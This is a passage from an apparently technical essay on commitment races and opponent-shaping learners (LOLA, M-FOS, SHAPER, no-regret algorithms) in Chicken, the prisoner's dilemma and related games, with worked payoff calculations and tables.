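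The result is less secure when the opponent is also long-lived because, as Wolitzky explains, the opponent may suspect that the other player will punish it even after it yields. Chicken largely avoids this problem if the stubborn driver is much more patient than its opponent. The opponent can guarantee itself a payoff of 0 by swerving, and 0 is already the most it can get against a driver who goes straight, so it has no worse punishment to fear. If both drivers are equally patient and both want a reputation for stubbornness, Wolitzky expects something like a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up.

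*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyzes such a contest between two players dividing a pie of size 1. Player i demands a share α_i, and the two demands add up to more than 1. With probability z_i, player i is stubborn and will never accept less than α_i. Otherwise it is rational and can yield at any time, but it gains by pretending to be stubborn. Player i discounts future payoffs at the rate r_i, so delay reduces the value of any share it receives.

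After the start, player 1 yields at a constant rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 - α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ - 1)

This rate keeps player 2 indifferent between waiting and yielding. The numerator is what player 2 loses by delaying its payoff of 1 - α₁, and the denominator is what it gains if player 1 yields first. Player 2's rate has the same form with the labels swapped.

The longer both players hold out, the more convinced each becomes that the other is stubborn. Both must become certain at the same moment, after which neither yields. The player whose stubbornness would otherwise take longer to establish is the weaker one, and it makes up the difference by yielding immediately with some probability. A player is stronger if it demands less, faces a more impatient opponent or is more likely to be stubborn.

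If both players demand two thirds of the pie and discount at a rate of 0.1 per period, each yields at a rate of 0.1 per period. When each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither yields at the start, and half of all contests last longer than about 3.5 periods. A rational player expects a payoff of one third, the same as from yielding at once, because the delay cancels out any gain from holding out. If player 2's chance of being stubborn rises to 5%, player 1 yields immediately with probability 80%, and a rational player 2 expects 0.6.

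The clash lasts forever only if both players are truly stubborn, which happens in one pair in 10,000 when each player has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Abreu and Gul also let players choose which stubborn demand to imitate. With a wide enough range of demands, delay disappears as truly stubborn players become very rare, and the more patient player gets the larger share.

M-FOS and SHAPER had finished training before they met in the 2026 tournament, and they behaved like two stubborn players who can never yield. In Abreu and Gul's model, rational players eventually yield because they can still choose to. The model therefore implies that clashes can last between agents that cannot adapt, but will usually end between agents that can.

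### Can the other agent tell?

A naive learner doesn't need to know that its opponent is slow. In the calculation for Chicken, B's update depends on A's current policy, not on A's learning rate. If A keeps going straight, B yields without forming any belief about whether A will change. Like Levine and Fudenberg's short-lived opponents, a naive learner cares only about its immediate payoff. However, the learner does need to observe or estimate A's policy. Garrido-Merchán makes the general point that an agent can lead only if the follower can observe its policy.

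A LOLA agent is harder to lead, because its update includes a guess about how far the other agent will move. Suppose A always goes straight and has a learning rate of zero. A LOLA driver B that also starts out always going straight, with a look-ahead rate above 0.0075, will keep going straight indefinitely. If B instead set its look-ahead rate to A's true learning rate of zero, its gradient would be the naive -30 and it would learn to swerve. So A's slowness works as a commitment against a LOLA agent only if that agent can detect it and adjusts its predictions. Abreu and Gul's players become more convinced that their opponent is stubborn each time it fails to yield, but the standard LOLA update includes no such adjustment.

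B may find it difficult to tell whether A is a slow learner. B could watch how much A's policy changes, but a policy can stay the same for other reasons. A learner that adjusts log-odds barely changes its policy when it is close to certainty, even at a high learning rate, and any learner keeps its policy when it is already playing its best response. Zrnic and colleagues assume that the organisation can measure how often people adapt, which is plausible for a large online platform with plenty of data. They also assume that only the organisation can choose its speed.

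Even a correct measurement of an agent's learning rate can become outdated, because the agent's operators can usually raise the rate later. A low rate is therefore a weak commitment unless something prevents them from changing it. An opponent that knows this has a reason to hold out, since enough crashes might persuade the operators to let the agent adapt faster.

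## Whether designers are pushed towards learners that look further ahead

Designers choose the learning algorithms their agents run, and each has a reason to choose one that beats the others. In this designers' game, each designer picks an algorithm and receives what their agent earns. If agents that looked further ahead than their rivals always earned more, designers would keep raising the look-ahead rate η. In Chicken, they could reach the rates at which first-order LOLA drivers crash.

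### Choosing a look-ahead rate

Hutter compared LOLA agents with look-ahead rates of 1, 3, 10 and 30. The agents' own learning rate was always 1, so an agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 expected its opponent to move three times as far in one step as a naive learner would. The agents could predict each other's moves, as in Hutter's single-round Chicken described earlier. Each pair took 1,000 learning steps, and the designers then received their agents' payoffs from one final round. Giving them the payoffs from the whole of a long training run instead made little difference. The tables show the row designer's average payoff over 100 runs.

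| Prisoner's dilemma | vs η = 1 | vs η = 3 | vs η = 10 | vs η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| η = 3 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| η = 10 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| η = 30 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 28.0 | 23.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a rate of 3 scores within half a point of the best reply to every other rate, and two designers who both choose it get almost the full 30 points. Designers do clearly worse only when both choose a rate of 30, and either could fix that by choosing a lower rate.

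Designers have a reason to move from no look-ahead to some. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues used, replacing a naive learner with LOLA raised the designer's score from -1.98 to -1.30 against a naive opponent and from -1.52 to -1.09 against LOLA. Both designers gain if both switch.

| Chicken | vs η = 1 | vs η = 3 | vs η = 10 | vs η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
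| η = 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| η = 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| η = 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

The choice of rate matters much more in Chicken. A rate of 3 beats a rate of 1 by 33.0 to 9.8 and a rate of 10 by 39.4 to 1.0. But more look-ahead is not always better, since a rate of 1 beats a rate of 10 by 40 to 0. Hutter suggests that this is because an agent with a very high rate assumes its opponent will follow the opponent's current gradient for a long way, which becomes a poor assumption.

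A designer who starts at 1 therefore has a reason to move to 3 but no reason to go further. Two designers who both choose 3 average 21.2 each, well below the 30 they would get if both drivers swerved. That is not clearly worse than the 22.5 they would average if both stayed at 1, because the margin of error is almost 4 points. The escalation doesn't produce a clash. When the rates differ, the two payoffs add up to roughly 40, the total when one driver wins and the other yields.

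These results come from exact gradients and only four rates, so some other rate might beat 3.

### A game where the higher rate keeps winning

The incentives are worse in the tandem game. Two riders using the restrained algorithm SOS do better than two using LOLA, but when Hutter matched the two algorithms against each other, LOLA exploited SOS. Each designer does better by choosing LOLA, whatever the other chooses, although both would prefer that both choose SOS. This makes the choice of algorithm a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects designers who cannot coordinate to choose LOLA.

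Direct calculation shows that the look-ahead rate has the same problem. Suppose both riders use LOLA with different rates, each below one half. The rider with the higher rate will push until the combined force s reaches a higher level than the other rider will accept. Because s settles between these two levels, the rider with the higher rate keeps pushing harder and the other keeps easing off. One rider's payoff rises and the other's falls, both without limit.

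Each designer therefore wants a higher rate than the other, but both lose if they raise their rates together. This escalation is harmful in the same way as a commitment race, but it is over foresight instead of timing. It depends on an unusual feature of the game, which is that riders can push without limit, whereas in Chicken a driver's probability of going straight cannot exceed 100%.

### Modelling the opponent more deeply

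A designer could also give an agent a more sophisticated model of its opponent. In the original LOLA experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a second-order agent, which has such a model, did worse against a LOLA agent than an ordinary LOLA agent did.

In the one-parameter version of Chicken, a second-order driver in a clash with a LOLA driver learns to swerve. Its deeper model saves its designer from a payoff of -30, but the LOLA driver's designer does better, with a payoff of 40.

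Adding levels can also make an agent's model less accurate. *COLA* measured the mismatch between how higher-order LOLA agents expected each other to update and how they did update. One test used matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. At a look-ahead rate of 1, going from ordinary to fourth-order LOLA reduced an already tiny mismatch by a factor of about 2,000. At a rate of 10, the same change increased it from 0.06 to 6.56. Adding levels may therefore not help a designer who also wants an agent to look further ahead.

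The results for M-FOS show that deeper shaping can improve an agent's score when it does not rely on a formula for the opponent's update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS exploited LOLA so heavily that LOLA scored less than the -2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an agent that could see M-FOS's next policy and took 1,000 gradient steps to calculate a best response. M-FOS extorted this agent too, scoring -0.71, so seeing the next policy did not protect an agent that always chose the best immediate reply.

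In this tournament, M-FOS did better than any other algorithm against each of the four opponents: M-FOS, LOLA, M-MAML and a naive learner. If all designers choose M-FOS for that reason, their agents score -1.01 each, almost the score for full cooperation, so deeper shaping benefits everyone. But M-FOS's advantage over LOLA depended on the optimiser. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS separately for each opponent, and a designer who doesn't know which opponent to expect can't know which version to choose.

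In the same comparison on their version of Chicken, no algorithm is always best. Without a learned opening, LOLA is the best reply to M-FOS, M-MAML is the best reply to LOLA, and M-FOS is the best reply to M-MAML. Because the best replies form a cycle, designers have no fixed direction in which to escalate. If two designers both choose LOLA, their agents crash often, so either designer would gain by choosing a different algorithm.

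### Algorithms that are best replies to each other

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) call a pair of learning algorithms a learning equilibrium if neither designer could get a higher long-run average payoff by submitting a different algorithm. This is stricter than requiring the agents to settle on an equilibrium of the underlying game. Two naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma reach such an equilibrium by both defecting, but either designer might gain by replacing their naive learner with a shaper.

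Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, applies tit-for-tat to how an agent learns. The agent learns one policy that maximises a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of the two payoffs, and a punishment policy that minimises the other agent's payoff. It then checks how well the other agent's behaviour fits a model in which that agent is learning to cooperate. If a more flexible model fits much better, the agent uses its punishment policy for one episode.

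In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, copies of this algorithm learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that simulates the test and behaves selfishly only when it predicts that it will escape detection. The exploiter mostly cooperated, apparently because it predicted punishment otherwise. The sensitivity of the test is a strategic choice, so designers could still compete to detect and hide selfish learning.

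Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) prove in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* that an algorithm resembling tit-for-tat is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games. Chicken is symmetric, so designers whose agents play it repeatedly need not be forced into an arms race. But a game can have many learning equilibria. Clifton and Riché warn that designers who choose among them independently may do badly, and their method requires designers to agree on a measure of welfare. Kokotajlo's two AIs with different bargaining solutions lack such agreement.

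Some work finds cooperation without any such agreement. *Learned Collusion* (2023) examines agents that estimate the value of each action and nearly always choose the one with the highest estimate. These agents can be biased towards certain actions, such as cooperating. When the biases adjust towards best replies to each other, the stable ones strongly favour cooperation across many payoff structures. The incentive here is to change what an agent favours, and the agent doesn't need to predict how its opponent learns.

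### Which learning rules survive selection

Designers may also copy whatever has worked for others. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues modelled this process with two learning rules in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022). A selfish learner tries small random changes to its policy and keeps those that raise its own payoff. A learner using the other rule, fairness-mediated team learning, tries to raise the total payoff when the two players earn similar amounts and to reduce the gap when they don't.

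In the main prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs, whereas a selfish learner paired with a fair one usually learned to cooperate. Starting from mutual defection, the fair learner cooperates occasionally because this raises the total payoff, even though it lowers its own. It can then make its cooperation conditional, which gives the selfish learner a reason to cooperate too.

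McAvoy and colleagues then let the more successful rule spread through a population. When they measured success after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. After about 60 steps, fair learning took over even if it started rare. In between, the result depended on which rule was more common at the start. Designers who judge algorithms by their early results may therefore choose a different one from designers who wait.

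Biologists call Chicken the snowdrift game. The fair rule also won in this game over long horizons, provided that mutual cooperation gave a higher payoff than taking turns to yield, as it does in Hutter's version. If taking turns gives the higher payoff, selfish learning can survive, because two selfish learners already tend to reach the highest total, even if they divide it unequally. The study included no shapers, so it doesn't show whether fair learners would survive against agents such as M-FOS.

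Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, asked how strongly learners should respond to payoffs. In their main model, a player occasionally compares its current move with the alternative and switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(-βd))

where d is the payoff it would gain by switching and β is its sensitivity. At β = 0 it switches half the time whatever the payoffs. At high β it almost always takes the better move. Sensitivity can itself evolve, since learners that earn more leave more offspring.

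In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection raises sensitivity without limit. Learners get better at finding the selfish move, so average payoffs fall. In the snowdrift example, sensitivity rises from zero but stops at 5.58, where neither a slightly noisier nor a slightly more responsive learner does better.

The advantage of noise comes from an asymmetry in the payoffs. Mutual swerving pays 1 and a crash pays 0. If only one driver goes straight, that driver gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.1. A noisy learner with β = 2 that is swerving while its opponent goes straight loses only 0.1 by going straight too, so it does so 45% of the time when it reconsiders. The more responsive opponent then tends to swerve, which raises the noisy learner's payoff to 1.5. Switching back would now lose it 0.5, so it does that only 27% of the time when it reconsiders. The noisy learner gets the higher payoff without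 holding a stance for long, so its advantage doesn't come from commitment.

Limited sensitivity to payoffs loses its advantage when crashes are severe enough. In Couto and colleagues' model, selection in Chicken favours limited sensitivity only if the winner would lose more by swerving than the loser would by going straight. In Hutter's payoffs the winner would lose 10 and the loser 30, and in Lu and colleagues' version they would lose 1 and 99. The model therefore predicts ever-increasing sensitivity in both games, which means that selection favours learners that respond strongly to payoffs in the games where a clash is most harmful.

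### Whether it pays to choose first

In Hutter's Chicken, a designer has a reason to choose a particular look-ahead rate but gains little by announcing it before the other designer does. A designer who publicly commits to 3 can expect the rival to choose 3 as well. Committing to 1 lets the rival exploit the designer by choosing 3, and committing to 10 or 30 is even worse.

The 2026 tournament run by Lee and colleagues gives designers different incentives. In their version of Chicken, SHAPER earned 3.92 against a naive learner, which earned 0.98. A designer who knows that the rival has deployed SHAPER does best by deploying the naive learner, since every other algorithm in the tournament earned less against SHAPER. SHAPER is also the best reply to a naive learner. Each designer would therefore like to be the one with SHAPER, and the first to deploy it visibly and irreversibly would gain, so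 the commitment race would move from the agents to their designers.

Deeper modelling can instead give designers a reason to wait. A designer who waits can train an agent against the algorithm that the rival has already chosen, as Lu and colleagues did with M-FOS. With this training, M-FOS exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, M-FOS did not win when it had to start from a random policy, but it did once it could also prepare its opening. Designers may therefore do better by choosing last, so long as their agent can still influence the opponent before the opponent settles on a stance. None of these experiments let designers decide when to deploy, so they don't show whether the advantage of waiting would outweigh the advantage of committing first.

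## What theorems say when both players want to lead

In Chicken, a designer who commits first hopes for the leader's payoff of 40. If both designers hope for it, they are hoping for a total of 80, but no outcome gives the pair more than 60.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem on a smaller scale. A leader can get up to about 36.7 while leaving the other player 10, the payoff for mutual defection, if both cooperate in a third of the rounds and the leader alone defects in the rest. If both players demand the leader's payoff, their demands total about 73.3, again more than the two can earn together, which is at most 60.

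A game's excess claims are what two leaders would claim minus what the pair can get. They are 20 in Chicken and 13.3 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The games differ more in how much worse a player does by clashing than by yielding. In Chicken, a player gets -30 by clashing and 0 by yielding, a difference of 30. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 10 by clashing, about the same as a fully extorted player gets, so the difference is close to zero.

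Write L for the leader's payoff, Y for the payoff from yielding and C for the payoff from a clash. Holding out is then better than yielding as long as the chance of a clash is below

(L - Y) / (L - C)

| Game | Two leaders' claims | Most the pair can get | Excess claims | Cost of a clash | Break-even chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken (Hutter) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 57% |
| Chicken (Lu and colleagues) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 99 | 2% |
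| Chicken (Lee and colleagues) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Hutter) | 73.3 | 60 | 13.3 | about 0 | about 100% |
| Stag Hunt (Lee and colleagues) | 8 | 8 | 0 | – | – |

The tournaments fit this pattern, though differences in training may also have mattered. M-FOS yielded to LOLA where the break-even chance was 2%, crashed into SHAPER where it was 75%, and cooperated with SHAPER in Stag Hunt.

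### Leading against a no-regret learner

Most theorems about learners in games assume a performance guarantee instead of a particular update rule. A player's regret over a match is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move throughout, with the opponent's moves unchanged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

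A standard example is exponential weights, which plays a move more often the more that move would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds its regret when the learning rate is suited to the length of the match. For a 10,000-round match of Hutter's Chicken, the bound is about 1.2 points per round.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that a player who knows the game can get arbitrarily close to the leader's payoff against any no-regret learner. They assumed that the learner has no move that some mixture of its other moves always matches or beats.

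Chicken shows why this works. Suppose A always goes straight. Each time the learner also goes straight, the two crash and the learner's regret rises by 30, so with an average regret of 1.2, they crash in at most about 4% of rounds. A therefore averages at least 37 points, and this minimum approaches 40 in longer matches.

Deng and colleagues also proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, its opponent cannot average more than the leader's payoff. Swap regret is a stricter measure of regret that compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each of its moves separately, for instance by going straight wherever it swerved and swerving wherever it went straight. The limit holds because, across the rounds where the learner made a given move, that move must be close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent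 therefore earns no more in those rounds than it could have by committing to that average from the start.

When the learner has only two moves, any no-regret algorithm also has vanishing swap regret, so the limit of 40 applies to all of them in Chicken. With three or more moves, some learners are easier to exploit. A mean-based learner favours whichever move has the best record so far. In some games, an opponent can play one way to shape that record, then switch and profit while the learner is still responding to the earlier play.

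In these theorems, the leader's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is the single-round figure of 10, not 36.7. Cooperating adds 10 to a learner's regret in every round, whatever its opponent does, so a no-regret learner almost stops cooperating and nobody can extort it for long. The naive learners that shapers did extort were adjusting whole policies, whose payoffs included the other player's reactions.

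Ordinary regret ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. A learner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 30 a round and has a regret of 10, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 40. But tit-for-tat would have answered constant defection with defection, leaving the learner with about 10 a round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) discusses other definitions of regret that account for the opponent's responses.

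Deng and colleagues' theorems have only one strategic player, so they don't involve a race. But that player can still lose many points by committing late against a mean-based learner. Suppose A swerves for 300 rounds and then always goes straight. By direct calculation, going straight then leads swerving by 3,000 points in the learner's record, and each crash reduces that lead by 30. A has to crash for about 100 rounds before the learner yields. The pressure to start early comes from the learner's long memory, and a learner that gives recent rounds more weight would yield sooner.

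Several later papers still assume only one strategist. *Playing against no-regret players*, a 2022 paper, shows that a leader facing two or more learners can earn less than its usual leader's payoff. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) gives the strategist advice about which algorithm the learner uses. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) examines how much a strategist can extract from a common family of learners in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

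### When learning is a good reply to learning

In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023), both players choose their algorithms, announce them at the same time, and are bound by them for the whole match. The theorem gives the condition under which two algorithms with vanishing swap regret can be best replies to each other.

The condition uses correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which each player sees its own signal, as drivers do at a traffic light, and does best by following it if the other player does the same. The average play of two learners with vanishing swap regret approaches such a pattern. Either player could instead lead and get the leader's payoff, so both have reason to keep learning only if some correlated equilibrium gives each of them at least that much.

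Chicken fails this test because the two drivers would need 80 points between them. By direct calculation, the best correlated equilibrium has both drivers swerving in 60% of rounds and each driver going straight alone in 20%, so each averages 26 points. Brown and colleagues show how to build a pair of learners that reaches any chosen correlated equilibrium. The learners follow a schedule, and each switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other departs from the schedule too often. But a designer whose learner gets 26 points could get 40 by replacing it with a driver that always goes straight.

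If each designer chooses between a learner of this kind and a driver that always goes straight, the long-run payoffs are:

| | Learn | Always go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | 26, 26 | 0, 40 |
| Always go straight | 40, 0 | -30, -30 |

The designers are playing Chicken again, with a smaller reward for mutual restraint. An outcome where one leads and the other learns is stable, but the theorem does not determine which designer gets to lead.

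In the prisoner's dilemma, two no-regret learners are best replies to each other. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, and it pays each player 10, the same as the leader's payoff in the single-round game. Neither designer gains by switching algorithms alone, even though the result is poor for both.

Brown and colleagues also prove that in almost every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, at least one player gains by abandoning this kind of learning. Chicken has such equilibria, so having one is not enough to make learning stable. The theorem covers two strategic designers, but they commit simultaneously, so neither can try to commit first.

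Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found in simulations that a stronger regret guarantee does not necessarily help a designer. They matched exponential weights against an algorithm with a stronger guarantee, vanishing swap regret, in Battle of the Sexes, where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Exponential weights earned an average payoff of 0.70, and the other algorithm earned 0.36.

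This happened because the stronger algorithm divided its experience among several internal learners and so learned about half as fast. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to compensate, the scores were 0.53 and 0.55. This agrees with the earlier calculation for two naive learners. In this game, insisting on the preferred outcome is the better choice unless the other player insists more than about 91% of the time. Both learners started at 50%, and below the 91% threshold the faster learner has the advantage.

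### Leading without knowing the game

A leader needs to know how the other player will respond. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has no strategy that secures the leader's payoff against every no-regret learner. Brown and colleagues give conditions under which such a player can find a nearly optimal commitment by holding one strategy until the learner's reply settles, then trying another. Against some mean-based learners, the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of moves.

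*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case in which both players are strategic. The players repeatedly play one game, drawn at random from several. Each player may receive a hint about which game it is, and each chooses an algorithm to maximise its own long-run payoff.

If one player knows the game for certain, there is always an equilibrium in which that player gets the leader's payoff. That player uses the leader's strategy every round, while the other uses an algorithm with vanishing swap regret. Deng and colleagues' upper limit means the leader can't do better against such a learner, and the learner's replies approach the best available.

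The less informed player has no such assurance. For any hint that falls short of certainty, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can construct a pair of games in which no equilibrium gives this player its average payoff as leader. Its own payoffs are the same in both games, so they don't reveal which one it is playing. As leader, it would want to play one move in the first game, for a payoff of 1, and a different move in the second, for a payoff of 2.

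This works only if the informed player reveals which game they are playing, and that player has a reason not to. In the second game, it gets 1 if the other player uses the move meant for the first game but only 0.1 if the other player uses the move meant for the second, so it does better by behaving as it would in the first game.

Playing more rounds does not solve the problem. In some equilibria the less informed player works out which game it is in but still cannot use that knowledge to lead. If it learned the game from an outside source instead of from its opponent's behaviour, it could get the leader's payoff. When neither player is fully informed, even the one with the better hint can fail to get the leader's payoff, because the other may discover the game first from its own payoffs.

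Not knowing a rival's commitments can protect Kokotajlo's agent. The disadvantaged player here, however, does not know what its rival wants. An agent that commits very early may know neither, and only its ignorance of the rival's commitments helps it.

The theorems of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cover two strategic players, but the players again choose their algorithms simultaneously. If both know the game, the same construction gives, for each player, an equilibrium in which that player leads.

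### Committing first to an unknown opponent

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) has the closest result to committing in ignorance of the opponent. One player commits to a learning algorithm without knowing its opponent's payoffs. The opponent sees the algorithm and plans its play for the whole match to exploit it.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat each algorithm as a menu of the long-run averages of joint play that an opponent could bring about. The opponent picks the one that gives it the highest payoff. One algorithm dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. Algorithms with vanishing swap regret all have the same menu, and no algorithm dominates them. But in many games, some other algorithm dominates exponential weights and similar methods.

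An undominated algorithm can still do badly against a particular opponent. In Chicken, a driver with ordinary payoffs will exploit a learner with vanishing swap regret by always going straight, which leaves the learner with 0. A player that commits to going straight gets 40 against the same driver. But against a driver who goes straight regardless, the committed player gets -30 while the learner still gets 0, so neither choice dominates the other.

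The choice therefore depends on the chance that the opponent is a driver who never yields. By the calculation in the first table, committing to go straight is better if that chance is below 57% in Hutter's version and below 2% in Lu and colleagues'. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) studies the broader problem of which learning algorithm to commit to when the opponent is unknown.

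Both players plan ahead in this model, but the learner always has to commit first. The model can therefore measure the loss from ignorance, but it cannot show whether a player would choose to commit before learning more.

### Misleading one's own agent

Designers can also create a commitment by giving an agent false information about its goals. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two users who each report their payoffs to a no-regret agent that plays for them. Both users may misreport strategically.

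In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs ½. If both firms report this cost truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces more and the rival's agent responds by producing less. The misreporting firm then earns the leader's payoff of 1/32, and by direct calculation the rival's profit drops to 1/64. When both firms misreport, they settle on reported costs of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each.

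This example also shows a weakness of excess claims as a measure. The two leaders' payoffs add up to 1/16, exactly what the firms could earn together as a monopoly, so the excess is zero. Yet both firms lose by trying to lead. The monopoly outcome is possible but not stable, since each firm would gain by producing more. The test in Brown and colleagues' theorem is stricter because it counts only outcomes that learners could settle on.

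The damage is limited because the firms can choose how much to misreport. If both produced the leader's quantity, the price would fall to their cost and they would make no profit. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example of another game in which misreporting leaves both users better off. They also prove that in a class of games resembling matching pennies, both users get the same payoffs as if they had told the truth.

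Chicken is in none of the classes of games the theorems cover, because learners in Chicken can settle on several different outcomes. Misreporting payoffs could still work as a very firm commitment in Chicken. Suppose a user tells its agent that a crash is worth 10 instead of -30. The agent now has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which going straight is always better. It learns to go straight, and a truthful user's agent learns to swerve. If both users tell this lie, their agents crash in nearly every round. Neither agent has a reason to change, because going straight is the best choice under the payoffs it was given.

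### Choosing when to bind

None of these theorems lets a player decide when to commit. Where both players are strategic, they commit either simultaneously or in a fixed order. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games with a separate commitment stage, but both players commit in that same stage. Abreu and Gul's players choose when to yield, but only after making their demands.

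Suppose there is a 30% chance that the other driver in Hutter's Chicken will never yield. Binding immediately is worth 0.7 × 40 - 0.3 × 30 = 19. Waiting to find out what kind of driver it is would be worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, because a player that discovers a stubborn opponent can swerve and get 0. But a driver who would have yielded may use the delay to bind first. If the chance of that is s, waiting is worth only 28(1 - s), and binding immediately is better once s exceeds about 32%.

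In a commitment race, s would depend on the other driver, who faces the same choice and has the same reason to hurry. A theorem about such a race would have to determine both drivers' timing jointly when both are strategic learners, their claims are incompatible, and each would learn something useful by waiting. None of the theorems above covers that case.

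## How hard a learned stance is to undo

Further learning can reverse a learned habit of going straight, so the habit works as a commitment only if unlearning it takes more time than the two agents have.

### How practice hardens a policy

Hutter's learners store their policies as log-odds. If θ is a driver's log-odds of going straight and p is the corresponding probability, the gradient with respect to θ is the gradient with respect to p multiplied by p(1 - p). This factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.000006 at log-odds of 12. Against an opponent that always goes straight, a driver in Hutter's Chicken would gain 30 points a round by swerving, but at log-odds of 12, a naive step with a learning rate of 1 lowers θ by only 0.0002.

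The table shows how long such a driver takes to back down, calculated directly for a single parameter and a learning rate of 1. The last column compares the driver's payoff with that of one that swerves from the start.

| Log-odds of going straight | Chance of swerving | Steps until swerving is as likely as not | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25% | 16 | 470 |
| 9 | 0.012% | 270 | 8,200 |
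| 12 | 0.0006% | 5,400 | 163,000 |

Hutter's simulations lasted 1,000 steps, so a driver that began one at log-odds of 12 would still have been crashing at the end.

It also takes a long time to become this firm, because the same factor slows the learning that builds the stance. A driver that starts at even odds and spends 1,000 steps beating an opponent that always swerves reaches log-odds of about 9.2. It then returns to even odds after about 330 steps of crashing. Unlearning is faster because a crash scores 30 points less than swerving, while a win scores only 10 more. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, unlearning takes 1/99 as long as learning, and in Lee and colleagues' version it takes just as long. A learned stance is therefore a strong commitment in a short meeting after long training, but a weak one in a long relationship, where the driver has time to unlearn it.

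With more than two moves, a learner can become more certain of a bad choice while a better one is available. Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the learner judges each move against its current average payoff. Moves much worse than its favourite pull that average down, so the favourite looks good by comparison and its log-odds rise quickly. The best move gains slowly because the learner rarely chooses it. In their example, three moves pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner starts by choosing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. It drifts towards the move that pays 0.9 and needs over 7,000 steps to leave it. A learner in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) spent about 8 million steps near a wrong choice.

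Tasks with several stages can add to the delay. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the learner's probability of choosing the best action at one stage falls until it has made enough progress at another.

Mei and Osband's update rule gives less weight to moves that do worse than average, especially rare ones, which removes the trap. The rule would not help in Chicken, which has no third move to reinforce the one the agent already favours. By direct calculation from their formulas, a driver who is nearly certain to go straight learns to swerve about as slowly under their rule as under the ordinary gradient.

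### Learners that stop trying alternatives

These calculations assume the learner has the exact gradient. In practice, learners usually estimate it from the moves they make, so a driver that never swerves gets no data on the payoff from swerving.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, worked out when a learned stance can become permanent. They considered a learner that happens to pick the same action every time and measured how fast its chance of picking anything else falls. With the ordinary gradient, the chance after t picks is roughly proportional to 1/t. These chances sum to infinity, so the learner will eventually try something else. With the natural gradient, which learns faster when gradients are exact, the chance falls exponentially. The sum is then finite, so the learner may never try another action again. They proved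 that the natural gradient has a nonzero probability of locking onto any action, including the worst.

Their proof assumes a single learner and payoffs that are all positive, so every action the learner tries gets some reinforcement. Subtracting a baseline, such as the learner's average payoff, changes this. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that a low baseline makes learners commit to whatever actions they happen to try, while a high one makes them less likely to repeat those actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the average payoff as the baseline can ensure that the natural gradient finds the best policy.

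In Chicken, this kind of lock-in can depend on an arbitrary shift in the payoffs. Adding 40 to every payoff in Hutter's version leaves the drivers' incentives unchanged but raises the payoff for a crash from -30 to 10. Because that payoff is now positive, a learner without a baseline becomes more likely to go straight after each crash. If it uses the natural gradient, it may accidentally lock itself into going straight.

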